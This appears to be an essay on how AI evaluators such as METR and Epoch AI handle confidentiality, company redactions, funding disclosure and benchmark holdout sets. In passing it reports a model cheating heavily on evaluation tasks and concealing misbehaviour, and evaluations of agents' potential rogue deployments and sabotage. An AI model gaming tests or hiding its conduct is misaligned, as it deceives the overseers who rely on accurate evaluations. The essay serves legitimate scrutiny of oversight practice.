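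The newer dataset is still a poor guide to China as a whole. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization that uses Epoch AI's data, warns that only three of the 86 sites then in the dataset were Chinese, which it attributes to the limits of open sources. Readers therefore get details about a few Chinese sites from the newer dataset and blurred figures for the country from the older one.

### When nobody has a better number

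A figure is blurred when somebody holds a more exact number and has decided not to release it. A figure can also be vague because nobody has a better one.

Precise figures can also be misleading. A data file on the Globaia website lists 213,211 H20 chips at the Alibaba site. This is an estimate based on the cooling equipment and assumptions about the chips, not a count. Epoch AI expects its estimates of a site's computing power supply, in megawatts, to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. That uncertainty alone gives a range of roughly 150,000 to 300,000 chips, so rounding to "about 200,000" would have been more honest and just as informative.

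In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organizations. It estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, as Tokenfeed's *The benchmarks have blinked first* reported. The 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. The estimate is vague because METR had very little evidence about where the model would start to fail more often than it succeeded, not because METR was concealing a more precise figure. Only five of its 228 tasks were at the long end of the range.

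With so few tasks, one more success can change the estimate a lot. In an invented example, a model attempts five tasks of 16 hours each, and its 50% time horizon is estimated from the simplified curve with the steepness b set to 1. If the model completes two of the five, the estimate is about 11 hours. With three successes it is 24 hours, and with four it is 64. METR fits its curve to all the tasks, which makes the estimate steadier, but the shorter tasks can't show where the model's limit is if it completes nearly all of them.

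METR calculates its confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It draws many random samples from its results, fits the curve to each and sees how much the answers vary. In its January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) insisted that its error bars should be taken seriously, because the answer can change a great deal depending on which harder tasks are chosen. Its staff may still believe that the true value lies in a narrower range than the interval. For example, the interval for the earlier model Claude Opus 4.5 went slightly past 20 hours, but METR said when it released the estimate that it would be surprised if the true time horizon were that long.

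The words "at least" in the Mythos Preview estimate probably mean that METR's best estimate was beyond 16 hours, the point where its measurements stop being reliable. The confidence interval starts at 8.5 hours, so METR had not ruled out a value below 16. For a reader who needs a cautious minimum, 8.5 hours is the better figure.

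## What can an AI company stop an evaluator from publishing?

Epoch AI collected the data it blurred, so it could decide how much to reveal. METR has less freedom when it tests an unreleased model, because it needs the developer's permission and the developer can attach conditions. A veto lets the developer stop a whole report, while a right to redact lets it remove particular facts, which can be nearly as damaging if the evaluator's case depends on them. METR uses six internal confidentiality levels to control which staff see a company's secrets (METR, 2026), but what the public sees depends on METR's agreement with the company.

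### From secrecy to approval

METR was still called ARC Evals when it first worked on company models, GPT-4 and Claude. It worked under an NDA and had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, but it published an account in March 2023, presumably with the companies' consent. METR later said that nobody should regard this work as an audit, because it hadn't had enough access for a proper evaluation and nobody had formally agreed that its findings would influence whether the companies released the models.

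METR now lists 15 model evaluation reports, and that account is the oldest. It marks 12 as partnerships and three as having no company involvement. Seven of the partnerships covered only OpenAI models, three only Anthropic models, and two both. The three reports without company involvement, all from the first half of 2025, were about DeepSeek and Qwen models. Their Chinese developers let anyone download them, so METR didn't need permission. METR can also test other companies' models once they are public, but then it learns nothing about a developer's private test results or its stronger internal models.

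OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 before METR published it in August 2025. In a LessWrong comment, METR's Lucas Sato listed what METR had removed: some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, background on an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI six days before publication, and details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist", which asks a developer to confirm facts that the evaluator's argument depends on. Sato wrote that the cuts hadn't affected METR's conclusions or tone, and considered company review reasonable for a report "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

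The exact wording of a checklist can matter. In a hypothetical case, a developer that confirms it "did not knowingly" train a model to hide its reasoning has confirmed less than one that says it did not do so at all. Readers who can't see the wording have to trust METR to notice such differences.

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard NDA, and its June 2026 summary of the tests disclosed that "OpenAI's comms and legal team required review and approval of this post" (METR, 2026). According to a footnote, METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the reviewers would look for confidential information and wouldn't judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review, and it could freely publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public. But if a conclusion about risk rested on anything still confidential,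 OpenAI had a legal right to keep METR from publishing it. METR therefore warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

This legal right mattered because METR couldn't rely on its own measurement. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on the test tasks that METR got a 50% time horizon of about 11 hours if it counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR trusted none of these figures, so it used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model wasn't far beyond the state of the art. If those scores were private and had pointed to a much more capable model, OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from saying so. METR's reassuring conclusion deserves less weight because it might not have been free to publish an alarming one.

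OpenAI doesn't seem to have used its power to protect its image. It approved a summary in which METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had tested the same way, and that the model had concealed misbehavior.

METR's *Updates* page describes both the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation and the September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 as "independent". METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had to approve the text. Readers wouldn't guess that from the word "independent" alone, and the note on independence is more informative.

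### How the Frontier Risk Report worked

METR tried a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. It wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, describes how the information passed from the companies to the public:

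1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about matters such as how it used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. It could have METR remove a fact or report it without naming the company.
4. METR wrote one public report about all the companies.
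5. One week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a courtesy draft, a copy for comment with no right to approve or block. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response.
6. METR published the report, including a statement about redactions.

The companies could keep their secrets out of the public report, but they had no right to approve it and couldn't stop METR from drawing an unwelcome conclusion from the information they had cleared. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements that required it to submit certain reports for approval.

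A company could leave the project without METR telling anyone, as long as it had not yet approved any of its non-public information for the report. Such a silent exit can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose eight companies join, two have an embarrassing problem, and one of those two leaves after reading its private report. METR then publishes a report on seven companies, one of which has a problem, and readers would put the rate at 14% instead of 25%.

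The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report evidently stayed, but readers wouldn't know if a fifth had joined and left. The option to leave can also help a company that never uses it. Companies could leave while they were negotiating over what METR could disclose, so METR had a reason to avoid upsetting them just when it might have wanted to argue for more openness. They lost that option once they had approved their information.

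METR's redaction statement also didn't cover everything the companies had removed. METR reported that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing else that was important to its conclusions. But it noted a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective judgment. The companies had removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR didn't mark those cuts.

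METR acknowledged that its relationships with the companies had influenced it. It offered silent exit partly to preserve those relationships, and it pushed back on redactions only when it thought the issue was fairly serious. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies' capabilities or safety.

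Leaving out weak and irrelevant claims is good editing. But if an evaluator leaves them out only when they would embarrass a company, companies with mixed evidence will look slightly better than they should. METR doesn't say whether it applied the same test to weak claims that made companies look good.

Readers probably lost more from the lack of comparisons. An official with limited staff would want to know which of the four companies to worry about most, and a company that knew it would publicly rank last would have a reason to improve. But the companies had agreed to a pilot with no established template, and they might not have joined if they had expected to be ranked. Comparisons would also have been unfair if one company had disclosed its problems more fully than another.

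A reader who commented on METR's post thought these admissions showed the structural limits of voluntary evaluation, and wrote that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". This was a fair description of the pilot. The balance may have shifted, because AI companies have pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But a company that must have an evaluator can still choose which one. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to several other organizations.

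### How to report on redactions without revealing them

METR also reviews risk reports, which Anthropic writes to argue that its models pose little danger. METR usually sees information that the public can't, so it has to tell readers whether that information matters without disclosing it.

The first of these reviews shows how this can work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered a report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might deliberately undermine people's work in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the full text alongside the version it planned to publish, and asked METR to comment publicly on the difference. METR judged the redactions by four criteria:

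- **Scope:** what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for removing it.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in openness.
- **Materiality:** whether any redaction affected METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

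METR found that the redactions were fairly small. They covered technical details about how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, differences between model generations, and the progress of its internal research. The published report marks each cut where it occurs, so readers can see which arguments have gaps. Anthropic said the cuts were meant to prevent misuse or protect commercially sensitive information, and METR agreed that everything removed fit one of those reasons.

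METR found only one group of redactions that mattered to its own assessment. Anthropic had removed information about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. This mattered because the report relied partly on the similarity between models. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic described the missing evidence in the public version. It told readers that METR had seen an estimate of the increase in effective compute (the combined effect of more computing power and better algorithms), but did not publish the number.

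METR couldn't publish everything it wanted from this review either. It sent Anthropic an assurance checklist but published only the questions, without Anthropic's answers. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it.

Private discussions changed the criticism that readers saw. METR disclosed that an earlier version of its review contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues, compared with 9 minor and 3 significant ones in the published version. It explained that Anthropic had fixed some of the problems and that some issues in the final version were new. Readers got a better risk report but less evidence of how good Anthropic's first attempt had been.

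METR has since become more open about revisions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it published separate reviews of the February and March versions, with an appendix on how the reviews differed. This makes it much harder for a company to fix an embarrassing mistake between the draft and the final report without anyone noticing.

METR did the same in May for its review of Anthropic's report on the risk from AI that automates research, and recommended that readers look at the original review. METR (2026) found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. For example, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" in a survey of how its staff used the model. METR also thought the survey was too small to show much about the overall risk. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of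 other evidence, including its own tests. This is fairly good evidence that METR can publicly disagree with a company it depends on for access.

In the updated version of the same review, METR explained that Anthropic hadn't asked it to comment on any specific redactions. But the risk report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had published only in summary, including internal tests, the staff survey and internal monitoring for signs of faster progress. Although METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, it "did not review the appropriateness of excluding this information".

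An omission of this kind is harder to spot than a redaction because a one-sentence summary of a private survey looks complete, with no black bar to show that something is missing. A company could therefore avoid awkward questions about redactions by writing a report that needs none. METR's four criteria would have been useful here too, since one can ask whether there is a good reason to keep a survey private as well as to delete a paragraph.

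### What tightened in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it couldn't publish all the relevant information itself because some would help malicious people and some, such as details of its computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic had brought six METR employees into its offices and provided their equipment, but kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

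By then METR had spent two months studying how much AI was speeding up research at the company. The project ran from August 12 to October 29 and used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use.

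Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the resulting report, a power as broad as the companies had over the Frontier Risk Report. But METR's right to discuss the redactions had become clearer. In its November reports, METR cites an approach to transparency dated October 14, under which it could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. For its current principles, METR now refers readers to a statement of its approach to working with AI companies.

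In its November report on acceleration, METR disclosed the heavy redactions and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see roughly what is missing. This is an improvement on the Frontier Risk Report, whose readers could only infer from a carefully worded statement that the unmarked cuts weren't important.

Some redactions were hard to describe without giving away the secret. Even a note that Anthropic had removed a chart about a certain training technique could tip off competitors, which is an example of what Bostrom calls an idea hazard. A vaguer description, such as "evidence about research productivity", would protect the secret, but readers couldn't tell how important the evidence was.

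METR was able to publish some numbers. Bot Mutiny reported METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of model abilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

METR estimates a twofold speedup overall, with a range of 1.3 to 3. That range is about as wide as the one from its published analyses, though the two measure different things, so the secret evidence may have done little to narrow it. The evidence may have mattered more for claims that outsiders can't easily check against a public index, such as METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

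The loss is worse because, as METR warned, much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous. The public loses little by getting only a conclusion that everyone would draw from the evidence, but it needs to see evidence that experts could reasonably disagree about, because someone outside METR and Anthropic might interpret that evidence better than they did.

The new terms did allow METR to publish an awkward comparison between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had given METR the private version for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which METR released together with the acceleration report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably but hadn't yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) pointed out that the private version was less certain.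 In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

Anthropic could apparently have redacted this comparison, since it concerned a non-public document, but it didn't. Without the private report, nobody outside the company would have known that its public wording was more confident than its internal analysis. METR also disclosed that it thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

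On October 20, while the acceleration study was running, METR published a separate review under terms that still let Anthropic veto it or redact any part of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed these terms. It covered another part of the August report, about AI that acts against its developer's intentions in high-stakes settings. METR had taken on the review before Anthropic's October announcement and based it only on the company's internal report. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review. METR expects different terms in future.

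The publication date of a METR report doesn't reliably show how free METR was to publish it. METR published without a company veto in May, needed OpenAI's approval in June, and gave Anthropic a veto over a review that appeared in October. The terms depended on the company, the type of work and the date of the agreement, so readers need to check the note on each report.

### Is the access worth the conditions?

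Some critics think METR has given up too much. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026), Gyges argued that METR was too small and not independent enough to check Anthropic, and that the company could revoke any authority METR had. Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a company would usually be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges praised METR's candor but thought presenting its work as a meaningful check looked like an attempt to avoid real oversight.

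The acceleration study gives some support to the complaint about size. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year of work for one person, which is very little for a company of Anthropic's size. The complaint about authority is harder to answer. METR's clearer right to discuss redactions came from an agreement with Anthropic, and the company could refuse the same terms next time. METR doesn't dispute this, and had already told readers of the GPT-5.6 Sol summary not to mistake that arrangement for formal oversight.

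METR's defense is that developers will share more if they know the details will stay confidential. It thinks a company can reasonably check a report for trade secrets, and that evaluators can learn how to do this work before anyone sets up a formal system. Without agreements with the companies, METR would probably have known much less about their internal models in 2026. An evaluator with no agreements could have published whatever it liked about DeepSeek's models, but it couldn't have compared the two versions of Anthropic's risk report.

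This is a better reason for METR to accept the conditions than for Anthropic to set them. Anthropic needs to protect its training methods, but it also gets to decide which facts count as confidential. A third party with no stake in Anthropic's success could settle disputes over redactions, much as a judge can read a secret document and decide whether to release it. That would keep Anthropic's methods from competitors without giving the company the final say over evidence that might embarrass it.

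Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that an evaluator should publish as much of its evidence as it can, because nobody yet has a settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Readers have to trust that the evaluator isn't lying, but they shouldn't also have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions. Cotra works at METR but was writing for herself, and METR's agreements have not always allowed it to meet this standard.

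Cotra thought this would help AI companies too. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share detailed information privately, so they learn about each other's safety methods mostly from publications. Public evidence would also let outside scientists take part in setting safety standards. These scientists have different incentives from company employees, because they would gain much less from faster progress but would still be harmed by a catastrophe.

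Her remaining argument, which bears on the criticism of METR, is that if evaluators publish only verdicts, a company can hire a friendly one and nobody will be able to tell. Publishing their evidence and methods would let other experts see which evaluators are competent. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. Gyges fears that METR will be too gentle with Anthropic, while these critics presumably fear that evaluators will be too alarmist, and published evidence would let both check whether they are right.

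Cotra accepted that companies' secrets make perfect openness impossible. Her example was METR's August 2026 investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published an appendix on its methods but not the prompts or code it used. Cotra still thought a careful reader of that report could interpret the evidence about as well as she could. Readers could not do the same with the acceleration report that METR published ten weeks later, because Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence.

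METR published its analysis of the benchmark scores, so Brinsa went a little too far in complaining that the public had received the verdict without the evidence. Still, people gave the verdict a great deal of weight despite the evidence that was missing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted the redactions but wrote that the report had moved many people toward shorter timelines. The AI Futures Project also relied on the report for its November forecast. These readers were partly trusting METR's judgment, which is reasonable given its record of disagreeing with Anthropic in public, but they couldn't check the most important evidence.

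METR could more easily stop companies from withdrawing unnoticed than win the right to publish their trade secrets. Before an assessment begins, it could announce which companies have joined, so that readers would notice if one were missing from the final report. Some companies might refuse to join on those terms. But METR tentatively plans to repeat the Frontier Risk Report in late 2026, and a company that has publicly promised to work with independent evaluators would find it harder to refuse then than it would have in February.

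## Do they say who paid for the work and who had access to it?

An agreement with an AI company can also prevent an organization from revealing the company's involvement. Epoch AI accepted such terms in 2024 for FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to the answers. The public learned of OpenAI's support six weeks after the launch, and of its access to the answers about a month after that.

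### The FrontierMath affair

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot of the benchmark. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders, and OpenAI agreed to provide money and technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

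Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to say publicly that OpenAI was involved. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only in time for the December 20 announcement of its new model, o3. The paper Epoch AI published in November therefore didn't acknowledge OpenAI's support.

The benchmark became famous when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The same day as the announcement, Epoch AI added a footnote to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Readers couldn't tell from the footnote that OpenAI owned the problems or could look up the solutions.

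More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for FrontierMath. They signed NDAs to keep the problems secret, and most reportedly assumed that only Epoch AI would use their work. In January 2025, one of Epoch AI's contractors complained on LessWrong that the contributors had not been told about OpenAI's involvement. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025), published in Fortune, reported the complaint along with criticism from Gary Marcus, a well-known skeptic of claims about advanced AI. Marcus thought OpenAI had staged the o3 presentation to look closer to human-level AI than it was. He wanted the company to disclose its business arrangement with Epoch AI and any advantage it had gained.

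The contributors objected for a different reason. They learned who owned their problems too late to take them back. A mathematician who is worried about AI might gladly write problems for a nonprofit that tracks the technology but refuse to do so for a company that builds it.

### Three accounts of one contract

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, gave the organization's first explanation. He apologized and said that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding earlier. The Decoder quoted him as saying that Epoch AI should have pushed harder for the right to be open, "particularly with the mathematicians creating the problems". He also said that Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, but not which one.

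A few days later, Epoch AI clarified that it had needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, but that the agreement had never prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It admitted that many of them hadn't known.

In June 2025, Sevilla gave the third account, in which Epoch AI had disclosed the OpenAI funding only to contributors who explicitly asked.

The first two accounts are compatible if the contract barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI but let it say that an AI company was paying. Even then, the first account made the contract sound more restrictive than it was. Epoch AI was free to tell everyone that an AI company was paying, which was most of what a worried mathematician needed to know.

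The third account is harder to reconcile with the others. Besiroglu had said that Epoch AI didn't name the lab, while Sevilla's wording suggests that anyone who asked learned it was OpenAI. Sevilla may have been writing loosely, or he may have included conversations after December 20, when the name was public. Only the contract and Epoch AI's messages to contributors could settle this, and neither is public.

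The contract also can't explain what happened after December 20, when the restriction ended. An Effective Altruism Forum user called bruce, who compiled a timeline of the affair, wrote that Epoch AI had allegedly still not told the contributors in the following weeks. Most likely, nobody at Epoch AI was responsible for telling them, which would be less sinister than a plan to mislead them but had the same effect on the contributors.

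### The holdout set

A holdout set is a group of test problems that the tester keeps from a developer in order to check the developer's scores independently. In his January apology, Besiroglu said that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of FrontierMath, "with the exception of a unseen-by-OpenAI hold-out set", as Meyer reported. His wording suggested that this safeguard was already in place.

Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote at about the same time that the team was still developing the holdout set. He believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. An article in The Decoder repeated the confusion, reporting that Epoch AI had kept a separate set of problems private but also quoting Glazer's remark that the set was still in development.

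Epoch AI then clarified that it was finalizing a set of 50 problems. OpenAI would own these too and would receive the problem statements, but not the solutions.

The economist Paul Romer thought this made the safeguard worthless. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he argued that if Epoch AI could find mathematicians to solve the problems, OpenAI could pay others to solve them too. He compared the company to a rich student who gets the exam questions in advance and hires help to prepare the answers. Glazer had said OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its score. Romer replied that scientists think this way because a lie ends a scientist's career, but that a technology company may need a lie to last only until it has beaten its competitors.

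Romer was right that seeing the problem statements is a real advantage, but he had no evidence that OpenAI had used it. Solving 50 problems of this difficulty would also take a lot of expert time, and the people hired to do it could reveal it.

The holdout set came too late to protect o3's December result, so the public had only OpenAI's word. Besiroglu said the company had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems. But a company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it, by testing many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best. Suppose it tests ten versions on 290 problems, and each version has a 25% chance of solving each problem. The best of the ten will typically score about 29% by luck alone. The company can also learn which training methods improve performance on this kind of problem, which helps much more than luck does.

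An OpenAI employee said, in a statement that bruce collected, that OpenAI downloaded FrontierMath long after it had fixed o3's training data, and looked at the results only after choosing which version to announce. If that's accurate, the December score was fair. OpenAI has had the problems ever since, however, and the statement covers only o1 and o3.

Epoch AI did eventually finish the holdout set, and it now publishes what OpenAI can see. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported how one OpenAI model did on each part:

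| Private problems | What OpenAI has | Number | Solved by GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, not held out | Statements and solutions | 237 | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3, held out | Statements only | 53 | 42% |
| Tier 4, not held out | Statements and solutions | 28 | 25% |
| Tier 4, held out | Nothing | 20 | 55% |

If OpenAI had trained its model on the answers, the model should have done better on the problems supplied with answers. It did better on those problems in Tiers 1 to 3 but much worse in Tier 4, and Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems at least once, five of them in the held-out set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

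These results are some evidence against gross cheating, but they can't rule out a small advantage. With 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the gap would have to reach about 15 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5% level. The comparison is also valid only if the held-out problems are about as hard as the rest.

Tier 4 has the better design because OpenAI doesn't even have the statements of the held-out problems, which answers Romer's objection. Its weakness is that it holds out only 20 problems.

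The benchmark's answers turned out to be unreliable. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones across all four tiers. The GPT-5.4 scores predate these corrections, so they are less reliable than they look.

The errors might also help detect cheating. A model that works out a problem itself should rarely get the wrong official answer, unless it makes the same mistake as the problem's author. Epoch AI could therefore check whether OpenAI's models gave the old wrong answers more often than other companies' models did.

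### Did Epoch AI keep its promises?

In January 2025, Epoch AI promised to give contributors information about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. In June, Epoch AI added that it would keep ownership of future benchmarks and offer AI companies equitable access, either by publishing a benchmark or by selling access to any company. It has since released FrontierMath Tier 4 and a collection of unsolved problems called Open Problems, which give a first test of these promises:

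| Promise | Tier 4 | Open Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tell contributors first | Can't be checked publicly | Can't be checked publicly |
| Name the sponsor at release | Kept | Kept |
| Keep ownership | Not covered, since OpenAI had already commissioned it | Kept |
| Offer equal access | Not covered, and only OpenAI has access | Kept in its terms, but OpenAI is the only buyer |

In January 2025, months before releasing Tier 4, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned harder problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, which describes a dataset dated July 2025, mentions both the funding and OpenAI's exclusive access to part of the set. This is a clear improvement on the first release.

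The promises about ownership and access applied only to future benchmarks, and in the same June statement Epoch AI said that OpenAI would be the only AI company with access to Tier 4. Epoch AI therefore didn't break these promises, but FrontierMath, its best-known benchmark, still has the arrangement it promised not to repeat. Epoch AI acknowledged that this had reduced confidence in OpenAI's scores. The arrangement also affects competitors such as Google DeepMind, which in 2026 was a client for an evaluation of its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath, even though OpenAI has most of the benchmark's answers.

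Open Problems is a fairer test, because Epoch AI designed it after the affair. The collection contains questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, so there is no answer key. Each problem instead comes with a verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* announced the first 14 problems and named Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, in its opening line. Epoch AI also committed to sell access to the verifiers on the same terms to every buyer, and never exclusively.

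According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, OpenAI was the only buyer when the full collection launched in July 2026. It was still the only one Epoch AI listed in late November. OpenAI, which had exclusive access to the old benchmark under its contract, therefore has sole outside access to the new verifiers, although any competitor can also buy access. Epoch AI asks interested buyers to get in touch instead of posting a price, so outsiders can't tell whether the price deters smaller developers.

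A verifier is less valuable than an answer key but still useful. A company that has one can check thousands of attempts privately, while everyone else has to email a candidate solution to Epoch AI. The advantage is limited because buyers must report any success to Epoch AI and to the mathematician who contributed the problem, and because the problems are public. In August 2026, a researcher at Anthropic, which hadn't bought access, reported a solution to one of them, a 668-by-668 grid of plus and minus ones called a Hadamard matrix. Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI.

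The label naming Schmidt Sciences is accurate but incomplete. Epoch AI uses the proceeds from selling access to expand the collection, so OpenAI's money also supports it. Readers can find this further down the page.

Epoch AI's promise to contributors is the hardest one to check, although it concerns the people Epoch AI had treated worst. A mathematician who joined Open Problems after the first announcement could easily have seen who was funding it. Only Epoch AI and the contributors themselves know whether it told earlier contributors, or those who wrote Tier 4, about the funding. Epoch AI could publish the standard notice it gives contributors without revealing anything about the problems.

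### What the funding pages reveal

Epoch AI now has the most detailed funding page of the four research groups. It lists donations of $70,000 or more, nearly all with amounts and dates. The listed amounts from Coefficient Giving since 2022 add up to about $47.8 million, or about 96% of the total for all listed donations with a published amount.

The page is much less informative about companies. It lists three OpenAI projects without giving amounts: developing FrontierMath in 2024 and 2025, and a FrontierMath data audit and the Open Problems verifiers in 2026. Readers know to the dollar how much Epoch AI depends on a philanthropic funder, but they can't tell whether payments from OpenAI, whose models Epoch AI ranks, would cover 2% or 20% of the $5 million it spent in 2025.

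Epoch AI may also omit paid work worth less than $30,000 "for simplicity". This is in tension with its commitment, on the same page, to disclose any industry sponsorship of its research. An AI company could pay $25,000 for a small study without appearing on the list. Epoch AI might still name the company in the study itself, which would meet the commitment, but a private study would leave no public record. Setting a lower threshold for AI companies than for other clients would fix this with little extra work.

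Some clients also receive analysis that the public doesn't. Epoch AI wrote short private reports advising a British research agency and Sentinel Bio, then published only the data it had collected.

Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It reasons that the gains will be largest if AI becomes very important, which is when its work will matter most. This is a sensible hedge for a charity, but it gives Epoch a small financial interest in an industry whose prospects it forecasts. Epoch discloses that it holds these stocks, but not which companies it invests in or how much it holds. If it held only a broad index fund, saying so would remove most of the concern.

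METR has simpler rules, because it refuses money from AI companies and from employees of the leading ones. METR's *Why donate?* also rules out donations made at those employees' direction. Many of these employees are rich, and a company could otherwise fund METR by encouraging them to give. METR names more than a dozen donors, including foundations and individuals, but gives no amounts and ends the list with "many others", so readers can't tell which donors it depends on most. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) includes funding among the subjects covered by its internal secrecy rules, so METR may have left out some details on purpose.

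METR's conflict-of-interest policy covers more than money. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments of companies, where readers who may never look at a funding page can see them. Coefficient Giving requires staff who investigate or recommend grants to disclose certain close relationships. This rule matters because funders and grantees in the field often know each other well, but the disclosures mainly help the funder make its own decisions.

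The smaller groups publish less about their funding. On a page written around 2023, AI Impacts listed Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and unspecified private donors as its supporters, along with several past funders, but gave no amounts. Readers can find some of the amounts in the funders' own records. Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support*, for example, records a grant of $364,893 in June 2022. This works only for funders that publish their grants, so it doesn't help with the private donors.

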